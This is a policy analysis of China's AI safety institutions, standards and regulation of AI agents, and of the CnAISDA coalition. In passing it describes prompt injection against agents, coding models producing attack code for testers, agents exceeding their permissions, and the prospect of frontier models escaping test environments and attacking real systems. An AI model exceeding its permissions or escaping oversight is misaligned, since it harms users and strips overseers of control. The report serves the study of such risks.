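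Part of the contrast comes from comparing different kinds of document. The Framework is general guidance for a whole economy, and Sheehan and Singer liken it to the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST wrote for American companies. A specialised testing body will always have a shorter list. Comparing the tests themselves is fairer, and the difference remains. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT found in November 2025 that Chinese and foreign evaluators use similar methods to test for different things. Foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values.

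Shared words can also make the lists look more alike than they are. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's CISS in Beijing, found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a machine no longer working according to rules or human wishes and people no longer being able to manage it. TC260 has used the phrase more loosely. In 1.0 it also describes what happens to a system after an outside attack or improper use, and in 2.0 it refers to knowledge about weapons spreading beyond anyone's control. A count of how often Chinese documents mention loss of control would therefore be a poor measure of concern about a rogue AI.

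### Where CAICT ranks loss of control

In a 58-page report published on 24 November 2025 and summarised by AI Safety in China, CAICT proposed ranking AI risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) gives top priority to risks that are severe, likely and already present in existing systems. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are common but do limited harm. Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental tasks) are a "medium-low" priority. CAICT accepts that the harm would be very great, but it considers the event unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

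This position is coherent, and many Western researchers would have agreed with it a few years ago. Its weakness is that the ranking depends heavily on estimates of likelihood, so a change in that one estimate can move a very severe risk from near the bottom to the top. CAICT itself observed in its January 2026 report that companies using AI can hardly calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons.

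CAICT's tests are consistent with the ranking. It published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) along with the November report. It rated two high-risk and nine medium-risk. When testers posed as people without expertise and asked for malicious software, they got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The report did not cover biological or nuclear weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed those dangers.

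Ding noticed a similar narrowing in CAICT's regular safety benchmark. In April 2024 it included questions on whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity, but the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. In its January report, CAICT itself says that attention around the world has moved from broad risks to those that hold back the use of AI in industry.

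The ranking comes from CAICT, a single think tank under one ministry, which published it almost ten months before version 3.0 of the Framework. TC260, which answers to a different regulator, gave loss of control considerably more prominence in that version but did not rank its risks. The two positions may therefore be closer than they appear, since an organisation can include a danger in its governing principles and still spend most of its budget on something else.

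### The objection that "safety" includes political control

The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks Western researchers have been too quick to find common ground. Its researcher Alex Colville had in mind Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that China "cares about the same safety risks as us", and Singer, who had found a surprising degree of consensus in a safety pledge that 17 Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024.

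Colville replied by pointing to standards that the CAC released in March 2025. According to the China Media Project, they require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 main risks, and to update the questions every month. Some of these risks would be familiar abroad, but violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed the pledge also contributed to the standards. Colville concludes that when those companies promise "AI safety and security", they mean something that puts the party's political security first.

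Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, about Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's model recommended some but added official language about national unity. The test was small. In addition, the sample questions he used to interpret the standards come from a commercial supplement, not the standards themselves. But he reached the DeepSeek model through a foreign provider, which suggests that its developers had built the political limits into the model rather than just adding a filter to their Chinese app.

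His last and most serious argument is that some Western writers on AI safety count the use of AI to entrench authoritarian rule as a catastrophic risk in its own right. If they are right, others would want a safety institute to prevent part of what Chinese regulators call safety.

Sheehan and Singer concede much of this. They write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far, and they do not expect that to change. But they argue that Chinese experts have added other concerns. The text of the Framework supports this. In 2024, TC260 advised developers to remove data on pathogens from training sets. Doing so makes a model safer for people everywhere, regardless of how the developer changes its answers about Taiwan. Colville accepts that scientists and officials on both sides are right to seek dialogue about catastrophic risk.

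The two sides therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Clark's phrase "the same safety risks" is wrong if it means that the lists of risks are identical, and Colville has better evidence on what regulators were enforcing when he wrote. Even so, the lists overlap on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Sheehan and Singer considered whether the overlapping entries in version 2.0 were there to impress foreigners and found this unconvincing, partly because TC260 released the document at a domestic event when it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. The case is less clear for version 3.0. The foreign ministry cited it a day after its release, shortly before an expected meeting between Xi and Donald Trump, and the drafters recommend WAICO by name as a platform for cooperation. But TC260 again launched the document at the opening of cybersecurity week (Xinhua,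 *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026), and much of it consists of detailed instructions for the people who build, run and use AI systems in China, which suggests that diplomats are not its main audience.

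## How state-linked bodies turn safety frameworks into standards and rules

The Framework is not binding, so developers in China can ignore its advice unless a regulator or standards committee has put it into a document that companies have to follow. A small group of closely connected organisations turns the advice into such documents, sometimes within months.

### The bodies that write and enforce the rules

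The CAC has the most power. It writes binding AI regulations and reviews chatbots before companies offer them to the public. It also shares a leader with TC260, as a conference agenda published by SESEC (2026) lists Wang Jingtao as both a deputy director of the CAC and chairman of TC260. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that after its rules on generative AI, the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding law and kept its influence through TC260's technical documents. That was a fair description in September 2025, but it needs some revision because in 2026 the CAC introduced binding rules on human-like AI companions and backed two mandatory standards.

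TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, WG9, in March 2026. Until then, a group on emerging technologies had covered AI safety along with subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. According to Concordia AI, his vice-chairs come from the emergency response centre CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a national centre that evaluates information security. The group had 89 member organisations in April, and SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) lists the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens among them. American companies therefore have seats in the group that writes China's AI safety standards, but their membership does not show how much they can change those standards.

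At WG9's first meeting, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. The priorities TC260 published a few days later dealt with more everyday matters: the grading of AI applications, companies' security capabilities, human-like services, agents, guardrails and data protection.

CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, also works under the CAC. It warns the public about attacks and software flaws, and it organised the drafting of the Framework's second edition.

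The industry ministry has its own authority. It licenses telecoms equipment, runs its own database of software vulnerabilities and oversees CAICT. It also guides some of the work of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which is also TC260's secretariat, so the two regulators' networks overlap. The Standardization Administration of China has to approve any national standard project, whichever ministry proposes it.

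Companies and universities do much of the drafting. Sheehan and Singer found that the second Framework's acknowledgements name Alibaba and Huawei, along with research laboratories, universities and technical bodies close to the government. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, leads the drafting of the mandatory standard for agents. Company involvement gives the committees people who know how the products work, and it also means that companies help write the rules for what they sell.

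### From a framework to a binding rule

In January 2025, four months after the first Framework, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it. Sheehan and Singer report that some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by that autumn. Ten days after the second Framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading AI applications. According to a report on the Chinese portal Sina, WG9 voted in July 2026 to seek public comment on guidance for six sectors: broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services.

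The documents along this route differ a good deal in legal force:

| Document or procedure | Example | Binding? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | AI Safety Governance Framework | No | Nobody |
| TC260 technical document or practice guide | 2025 guide to AI emergencies | No | Nobody directly |
| National guidance document (GB/Z) | Agent Interconnection, GB/Z 185-2026 | No | Nobody, unless a regulator builds it into a licence |
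| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Security requirements for generative AI services | Not by itself | The CAC, in effect, when it reviews a service |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Labels on AI-generated content | Yes | The responsible regulator |
| Regulation | 2023 measures on generative AI | Yes | The CAC and other ministries |
| Security assessment and registration | Chatbots open to the public | Yes, before launch | The CAC |

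Under China's Standardization Law, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that does not meet a mandatory standard. A recommended standard is formally voluntary, but it can become hard to avoid once a regulator uses it to decide who gets permission to operate.

Generative AI is the clearest case. Under the 2023 measures, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the CAC before offering it to the Chinese public. TC260 described how to do the assessment in a February 2024 technical document, which it then turned into a recommended national standard. The standard lists 31 main risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". Although it is only recommended, a company that wants its chatbot registered has little choice but to follow it.

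The CAC can hold products back. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while officials finished the measures, then released several major products once the measures took effect in August, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. No AI safety institute in the Network has comparable power over a whole market.

However, the requirement applies only to services for the public, which leaves a large gap. Concordia AI reports that Chinese legal scholars, writing in *Science* with staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained that the country's rules exempt scientific research and the open release of models. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model, or publish its weights for anyone to download, without going through the procedure that governs chatbots. The scholars suggested more caution with frontier models because criminals might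 misuse open ones.

Extreme risks have also tended to receive less attention as documents become more practical. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that the first draft of the generative AI standard, from May 2024, did not specify long-term risks. In September 2025, the same month as the second Framework, TC260 issued a guide to AI emergencies. The guide covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and sorts incidents into four levels, the most serious of which includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Companies are to prepare response teams, run drills and report significant incidents to regulators. Concordia AI found nothing in the guide on weapons or loss of control, although the second Framework covers both. Companies could still report such incidents through the guide's channels.

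### Agents in 2026: warnings and a policy

AI agents are the best recent example of the whole process, because almost every body involved in Chinese AI safety took part within one year. It began with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in China in early 2026. People install it on their own computers or run it in the cloud, and it can use their files, programs and accounts.

The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued the first warning on 5 February, about security flaws in certain versions of the AI agent OpenClaw. In mid-March CNCERT warned of malicious plug-ins, misread instructions and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page that the agent reads. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", adding that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. The manual's title drew more than a million views on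 the social network Xiaohongshu, according to Concordia AI.

Much of this concern had a sound technical basis. In a public comment that March, FDD (2026), an American think tank that is deeply wary of China, cited a security firm's finding that 824 of roughly 10,700 agent add-ons on the ClawHub marketplace were harmful or unauthorised. FDD also treated prompt injection as a serious danger. CAISI, the successor to the US safety institute, had already asked the American public for advice on the subject in January, through NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The two countries had identified much the same problem at about the same time, but the bodies that responded in China included ministries with enforcement powers and a committee that could write standards.

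TC260 soon drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw. On 1 July it issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents (Digital Policy Alert, *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*, 2026). Four weeks later it released two more drafts, on AI browsers and on how agents interact, and gave the public until 12 August to comment, according to the industry group USITO (2026). None of these guides is binding.

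On 8 May the CAC, the state economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to improve at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper agent behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. The Standard calls these requirements rules, but lawyers on the legal site Mondaq point out that the text is a policy document. It sets priorities for ministries and gives companies a good idea of what they will have to do later.

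The ministries seem to use "loss of control" mainly to mean an agent that exceeds its permissions or drifts from its task, and less to mean a system that escapes human direction altogether. But some of the remedies, such as a reliable way to interrupt the agent, would help in both cases.

The ministries' policy also supports mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public safety, and promotes a Chinese protocol for connecting agents, according to a translation by the blog AppSec Adventures (2026). Geopolitechs thought the passages on registration platforms and digital identities read less like regulation of individual products than like a plan for a future internet in which AI systems interact directly.

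### Identity codes for agents

The protocol was published on 26 June in GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven guidance documents on how agents identify themselves, find each other, communicate and use tools. More than 70 companies helped write it under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to the ministry's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), a developer registers an agent with a service provider, which checks it, opens an account and issues a unique code and credentials. Before two agents work together, each must verify the other's identity. The provider can later suspend or revoke an agent's identity.

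If a traveller's AI agent booked a room through a hotel's agent and paid ten times the right price, an investigator could use identity codes to identify both agents and find out who had registered them. The codes would help with accountability, but they would not make either agent less likely to misread a price. They could also give the authorities a much better view of which agents operate in China.

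The ministry had commercial reasons too. Agents from different companies often cannot work together, and it considered foreign protocols such as Anthropic's MCP and Google's A2A inadequate for Chinese industry. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, describes the aim as lower costs and better security, so that more businesses adopt agents. The government's digital plan for 2026 to 2030 targets more than 90% adoption for agents and new smart devices, up from 40% in 2025, though Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* notes that the planners do not explain how they calculate the figure.

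The identity codes are voluntary, but SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that the Standardization Administration intends to make them mandatory after a trial period. By 21 July, providers had issued just over 2,000 codes to agents in important industries, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet.

On 6 November, before the conversion had taken place, the industry ministry published a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. Manufacturers must have the agent checked as part of the test that a device needs for its network licence. According to a clause quoted by the technology site IT之家, agents on these devices "should refer to" the GB/Z 185 series and carry a unique code. The wording is soft, but a manufacturer cannot sell a phone without the licence. A company that upgrades an agent on devices already in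 use must also submit a plan and then a report, which experts review before the service formally opens.

The Chinese site Yesky reports that CAICT and other testing bodies will keep a register of agent versions and the devices on which each has passed testing. This gives CAICT, known mainly for research and model tests, a new role in helping to run a licensing system.

### The mandatory safety standard

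The CAC proposed a binding safety standard for agents, and WG9 discussed it at its first meeting. According to SESEC's April description, the standard would cover agents from design to maintenance. Its main provisions concern identity, access to system functions and tools, data, activity logs, human intervention in high-risk operations, and emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that "agent" had no clear definition, that the technology was immature, and that binding rules could slow innovation.

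The Standardization Administration (国家标准委, 2026) approved the project on 27 June and listed it first among 29 mandatory standards. The CAC is in charge, TC260 manages the work, and the drafters are China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT. They have 18 months, which would put completion at the end of 2027. The administration also ordered an English version.

According to a report that Xinhua carried in July, the standard has a narrower scope, covering only agents offered to the public, and is expected to provide a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing. WG9 reviewed progress that month. The drafters were still working in September and had apparently not released a text for public comment by early December. The proposal could therefore still change considerably, and companies do not yet have to comply with it.

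Meanwhile, on 4 November, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, issued a voluntary pact on agents. They promised risk assessments, monitoring and automatic cut-offs for abnormal behaviour, according to 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). CAICT presented the pact as a response to the May policy's call for self-regulation, IT之家 reports. Around the end of the month the authorities approved another guidance document, GB/Z 242-2026, which Xinhua describes as a common technical basis for designing and assessing an agent's perception, reasoning, action, memory and learning. It mostly concerns agents' capabilities and, like GB/Z 185, is not binding.

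If the mandatory standard keeps its provisions on human intervention and shutdown, it will be an important exception to the pattern of practical rules omitting earlier warnings about control. It would still regulate products rather than the underlying models. For example, SESEC's summary includes no test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The drafters may still go further, since Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called on 1 September for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

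### The Cybersecurity Law and a general AI law

On 28 October 2025, China's legislature revised the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and added an article on AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethical guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article is in a chapter on what the state will support and promote, and Concordia AI concludes that it creates no new obligations for developers. Its practical value is that ministries can cite it as national law when they write their own rules.

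China still has no general AI law. According to Biometric Update, the government intends to introduce broader AI legislation but has set no clear date. Two groups of legal scholars have written model laws, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other around the China University of Political Science and Law. In early 2026, both groups gave more attention to extreme risks. The Academy group wants developers of foundation models and agents to monitor and prevent catastrophic failures, including those resulting from a loss of control. These are academic proposals, though some of the scholars also advise on policy. Concordia AI thinks a national law, if it comes, is now more likely to mention extreme risks.

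For now, most new duties will probably come through individual regulations and standards. These are faster to issue than a law, and officials can revise a standard more easily when the technology changes. But developers have to keep up with several ministries at once, and a general duty to prevent catastrophic harm has no obvious place among rules for chatbots, companions and phones.

### China in international standards bodies

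Three organisations in Geneva matter most for formal AI standards. ISO, the general standards organisation, and the IEC, which covers electrical technology, share a committee on AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, works on telecoms and network security. Chinese nationals have led all three. Zhang Xiaogang was president of ISO from 2015 to 2017, Shu Yinbiao was president of the IEC from 2020 to 2022, and Zhao Houlin was secretary-general of the ITU from 2015 to 2022. An American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, succeeded Zhao. The ISO and IEC committee on AI has had an American secretariat since it began in 2017.

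Senior posts are a limited measure of influence, because engineers from companies and national bodies do the detailed work. At the June 2026 meeting of the ITU's security study group, members proposed 78 new work items and agreed to start 71. These figures cover proposals from every country, so they don't show China's share. The high acceptance rate suggests that getting a topic onto the agenda is fairly easy, and that a count of Chinese proposals would by itself exaggerate China's power to set rules.

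The ITU (2026) told other standards bodies that its study group had set up a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents, which was due to start work in July. The study group also scheduled a working week in Chongqing for September. China published its own identity system for agents in June, so its delegates could bring a finished design while others were still discussing definitions.

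Chinese companies also send ideas to less formal bodies. In July 2026 four China Mobile employees submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical protocols. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes 55 measures of an agent's security, in four groups, and methods for testing them. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one expires in January 2027 unless renewed. It is an early proposal, but it comes from the company that leads the drafting of China's mandatory standard.

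One can see all this as ordinary technical work. Agents from different countries will need a way to identify each other, there is no international agreement on one, and a country with a working system would naturally propose it. American companies have spread their own protocols in the same way, and the American government has told CAISI to help secure American dominance of international standards. China has also let foreign companies into WG9.

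Others see a bid for influence, and much of the evidence comes from Chinese sources. The July report carried by Xinhua calls the mandatory agent standard an important step towards gaining a say in international rules. In 2026, TC260 set up a study group whose tasks include helping China make proposals abroad. Officials presented an English version of the identity standards at the World AI Conference in July, and etnet reports plans to produce Russian and Arabic versions and promote the standards in Southeast Asia. At the same conference, Chinese organisers began drafting "global guidelines" for industrial robots, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). SESEC considers it highly likely that China will develop its agent protocols at home and then take them to ISO, the IEC and the ITU. It also warns European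 companies that mandatory codes would directly affect their access to the Chinese market.

Both readings are probably right. An engineer can work on a real problem while the government that supports the work hopes to gain from the solution. China's ambition is well documented, but the results so far are modest. A translated guidance document and an individual's draft are far from being an international standard. Much of what China is promoting also concerns how agents connect, while the Network works on tests for dangerous capabilities. A Chinese success with identity codes would have little direct effect on those tests.

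### Where a foreign institute would find its counterparts

A foreign AI safety institute that wanted to work with its Chinese equivalents would have to deal with several bodies. It could discuss how to test a model with CAICT, and how to write good practice into a standard with WG9. It would report a dangerous software flaw to CNCERT or the industry ministry. Only the CAC could say whether a test result would affect a chatbot's registration.

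This arrangement makes some kinds of cooperation harder. The British institute can discuss its methods with other testers who have no power to punish a company. In China, such discussions may include an organisation that also censors political content or licenses products. One of WG9's vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the police ministry. Foreign officials have good reason to be careful about sharing unpublished attack methods or biological test data with such organisations.

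But an agreement with these bodies could have more effect than one with a purely scientific institute. If TC260 adopted a testing method developed with foreign specialists, the CAC could require Chinese companies to use it. Recognising each other's evaluation results, as Zhou suggests, would be a natural first step, provided the two sides kept tests for cyberattacks or loss of control separate from the political questions that Chinese assessors also ask.

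## The view that China has no single body to send

One explanation for China's absence from the Network is that there was no obvious Chinese institution for foreign governments to invite or for Beijing to send. In 2024 several Chinese institutions each did part of an AISI's work, but the government had not put any of them in charge. DigiChina concluded in February 2025 that the lack of a Chinese AISI had at least partly kept China out of the formal technical discussions. The best evidence for this view is the history of CnAISDA, which Chinese institutions launched three months after the Network's first meeting.

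### Several candidates and no official choice

In 2024 Elmgren and Guest searched public sources for government-linked Chinese institutions whose work resembled that of the British and American institutes. Their study, IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, rated CAICT the most promising partner for evaluations and TC260 the most promising for standards. The Shanghai AI Laboratory did relevant technical work, including a benchmark that covers whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. For international cooperation, they suggested Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. BAAI is closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West.

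Elmgren and Guest point out that, because of this division of labour, a foreign institute had to work out for itself which Chinese organisations had real authority, and could waste time on those that did not. A single body with an official mandate would also have had a regular procedure for consulting party leaders, which would have made decisions faster.

China had several candidates for an AI safety institute (AISI). In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at BAAI's annual conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese AISI. In July, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, publicly called for one. Some observers took the Third Plenum's call that month for a system to supervise AI safety as a sign that the leadership agreed. Beijing and Shanghai each set up a local body, websites claiming to represent a Chinese AISI appeared, and rumours of an announcement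 circulated for the rest of the year. By then China was already late, because the governments that would form most of the Network had endorsed the Seoul Statement in May.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which is based on dozens of interviews, explains that the government dealt with the competition by supporting a coalition, so it did not have to "pick winners". Choosing CAICT would presumably have strengthened the industry ministry at the expense of other regulators, and choosing either city's institute would have disappointed the other city.

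Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society, goes further in his part of *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), arguing that China spread AI safety work among several institutions on purpose, as it has done in semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology. Institutions in Shanghai are building much of the technical infrastructure for testing frontier models, while institutions in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why. If he is right, China never planned to build the AISI that foreigners kept asking about.

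In early 2025, Geopolitechs read the same structure less generously, as a sign that Chinese research institutions had no unified leadership on AI safety and that the government had perhaps not made up its mind. The events of 2024 fit this reading better, since rival websites and months of rumours do not look planned, though officials may still have come to like the result.

### The people behind CnAISDA

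Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to a small group of experts with good connections both in the government and abroad. Three of the most important work at Tsinghua University:

- Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. At WAIC in 2024 he said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".
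- Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and heads the Institute for AI International Governance. He chaired the advisory body that in 2021 published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control at all times.
- Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, runs a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. She became CnAISDA's main public advocate, although its website did not list her.

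The announcement of the British and American institutes at Bletchley gave these experts a model to adapt. Singer and colleagues believe the experts are sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, but think the government supported them mainly to take part in international discussions. That would explain why CnAISDA has a role abroad and hardly any at home.

### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA first appeared in public on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris summit. More than 60 experts took part, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), an account from Xue's institute. Xue chaired the event. The speakers included a vice-president of CAICT, the director of an industry ministry laboratory, and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who argued that powerful AI systems should have to meet safety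 standards before deployment.

The organisers also presented six proposals. They wanted the United Nations to be the central platform for governance, with the world's AI safety institutes leading discussions of common risks and sharing good practice. Singer and colleagues regard this as evidence that China was willing to discuss frontier AI outside the UN system, which it usually prefers. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the vaguer Chinese text calls only for early warnings about such systems.

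The body's English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suspect that each version suits its audience. The Chinese name also calls the body a research network. The English name may use "association" to avoid confusion with the international Network.

Fu presented CnAISDA to foreign readers in an article in the *South China Morning Post*. She also defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio's warning that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that such models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Her position was close to that of China's AI industry, so CnAISDA's best-known advocate was also defending a national interest.

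### Members and official standing

CnAISDA has eight founding members: Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID is an unusual member. It belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and has done little international work on AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent the "development" part of CnAISDA's name.

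Tsinghua is the centre of the coalition. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at the university, and many of its leading experts work there. At launch, CnAISDA's website named ten experts but no director, and did not explain the experts' roles.

CnAISDA's relationship with the state is harder to establish, and it remains unclear which ministry, if any, it answers to. Fu and the Tsinghua account both said the institutions had founded it with government support. The first official to confirm this publicly was Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state economic planning agency. He did so at WAIC in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on the conference. Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that the NDRC might be the sponsor. Huo's appearance is consistent with that guess but doesn't prove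 it.

### CnAISDA and the British institute compared

Britain's technology department, DSIT, gives the British institute's staff numbers and testing record in its annual report for 2025–26. For CnAISDA, the most specific information on resources comes from an October 2025 article by Elmgren, Singer and Guest, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
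|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | No dedicated staff in October 2025; no public figure since |
| Budget | £50 million a year when founded | No budget of its own in October 2025; no public figure since |
| Legal standing | Research organisation inside a government department | Coalition of institutions with government support; no published legal status |
| Access to models | Agreements with the major frontier developers | None announced |
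| Testing | More than 30 advanced models | None of its own; some members test models separately |
| Foreign representation | Member and coordinator of the Network | Describes its role as representing China in talks with AISIs |

The table makes China's testing capacity look smaller than it is, because the members do the technical work under their own names. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published tests of 18 models for dangers such as deception, self-replication, and help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a testing platform covering hundreds of benchmarks. Triolo considers the laboratory perhaps China's most capable evaluator of frontier models.

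But the Shanghai AI Laboratory also builds frontier models and has commercial interests, so Alibaba or DeepSeek might reasonably hesitate to hand it an unreleased model. Triolo adds that there is little public evidence that it has any legal power to demand one. The British institute also relies on developers' consent, so legal power cannot fully explain the difference. The institute does not compete with the companies it examines, and Britain has a department that can negotiate on its behalf.

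Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) says that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator", even though many state bodies have a stake in frontier AI. They include the CAC, the industry and science ministries, the NDRC, the foreign ministry, the police, the intelligence service and the army.

The bluntest early criticism of CnAISDA came from Geopolitechs, whose author called it "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body". He doubted that it would matter without a clear agenda, authority and resources, and expected it to represent China in talks with foreign institutes but not to test models in the near future. So far he has been right about the testing. His description of a loose network also fits what Elmgren and his co-authors found eight months later, when CnAISDA still had no website in Chinese.

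### Beijing-AISI, a city institute with a national-sounding name

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is a municipal body, though it calls itself Beijing-AISI, which makes it easy to mistake for China's national institute. It describes itself as a "new type" of research institution supervised by the city's economy and information technology bureau. It opened in September 2024 under Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI.

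Beijing-AISI does its own research, and in that respect it is closer to the British institute than CnAISDA is. It works on monitoring, evaluation and safeguards, and appears to test Chinese models. Triolo credits Zeng's group with pushing Chinese research towards studying catastrophic and even existential risks, through a set of tests called ForesightSafety Bench.

Zeng was also early to raise the idea of a national coalition. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In a speech at the United Nations that September, he showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", roughly analogous to an AISI. This name is a literal translation of the Chinese name under which CnAISDA appeared five months later. DigiChina also found an anonymous website from September 2024 that used the same Chinese name.

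However, CnAISDA's published list of members included neither Beijing-AISI nor the similar body in Shanghai. Zeng was included as an expert, and the Academy institute where he is a professor is a founding member. Leaving out both cities' new institutes would have avoided favouring either, but nobody involved has said publicly that this was the reason.

The British institute's meeting with Beijing-AISI in October 2024 can therefore support either side of the argument. It took place before China had a national body, so the lack of one did not rule out contact. But Beijing later left the Chinese institute out of its official coalition, which is the sort of uncertainty that Elmgren and Guest had warned about.

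### What CnAISDA has done since its launch

CnAISDA's first large public event after Paris was a three-hour plenary on development and safety at WAIC in July 2025. Concordia AI reports that none of the conference's main forums or plenaries had focused explicitly on AI safety before. Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton took part, and this was where CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, gave his public warning about biological and nuclear weapons. The organisers also released an updated set of voluntary company pledges.

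Elmgren and his co-authors thought the discussions were worthwhile even though they were only talk. The experts covered topics that were probably new to many in the audience, such as the systemic risks of AI agents and technical ways to verify international agreements.

A year later, on the evening of 18 July 2026, CnAISDA organised a smaller and more technical meeting during WAIC, where more than 70 people discussed frontier AI and critical infrastructure behind closed doors. They included members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), another account from Xue's institute. Yao described his team's work on automated testing and named three main dangers: misuse, loss of control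 over long periods of operation, and the erosion of human thinking. The participants also discussed how countries might recognise each other's standards and what role AI safety institutes should play.

Four of the six countries with named delegations belong to the Network, so people from Network countries do talk to CnAISDA. But a delegate to a trade and policy conference does not necessarily speak for an AISI, and no AISI has announced a formal agreement with CnAISDA.

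Some of the known practical cooperation has involved a single member of CnAISDA. Singapore, for example, has worked on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) with BAAI, one of the most internationally active members. But in March 2025, within weeks of CnAISDA's launch, the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations it names. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but Elmgren and his co-authors expect it to discourage exchanges with Americans because the limits are unclear for a subject as technical as AI.

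### Testing the explanation against other countries

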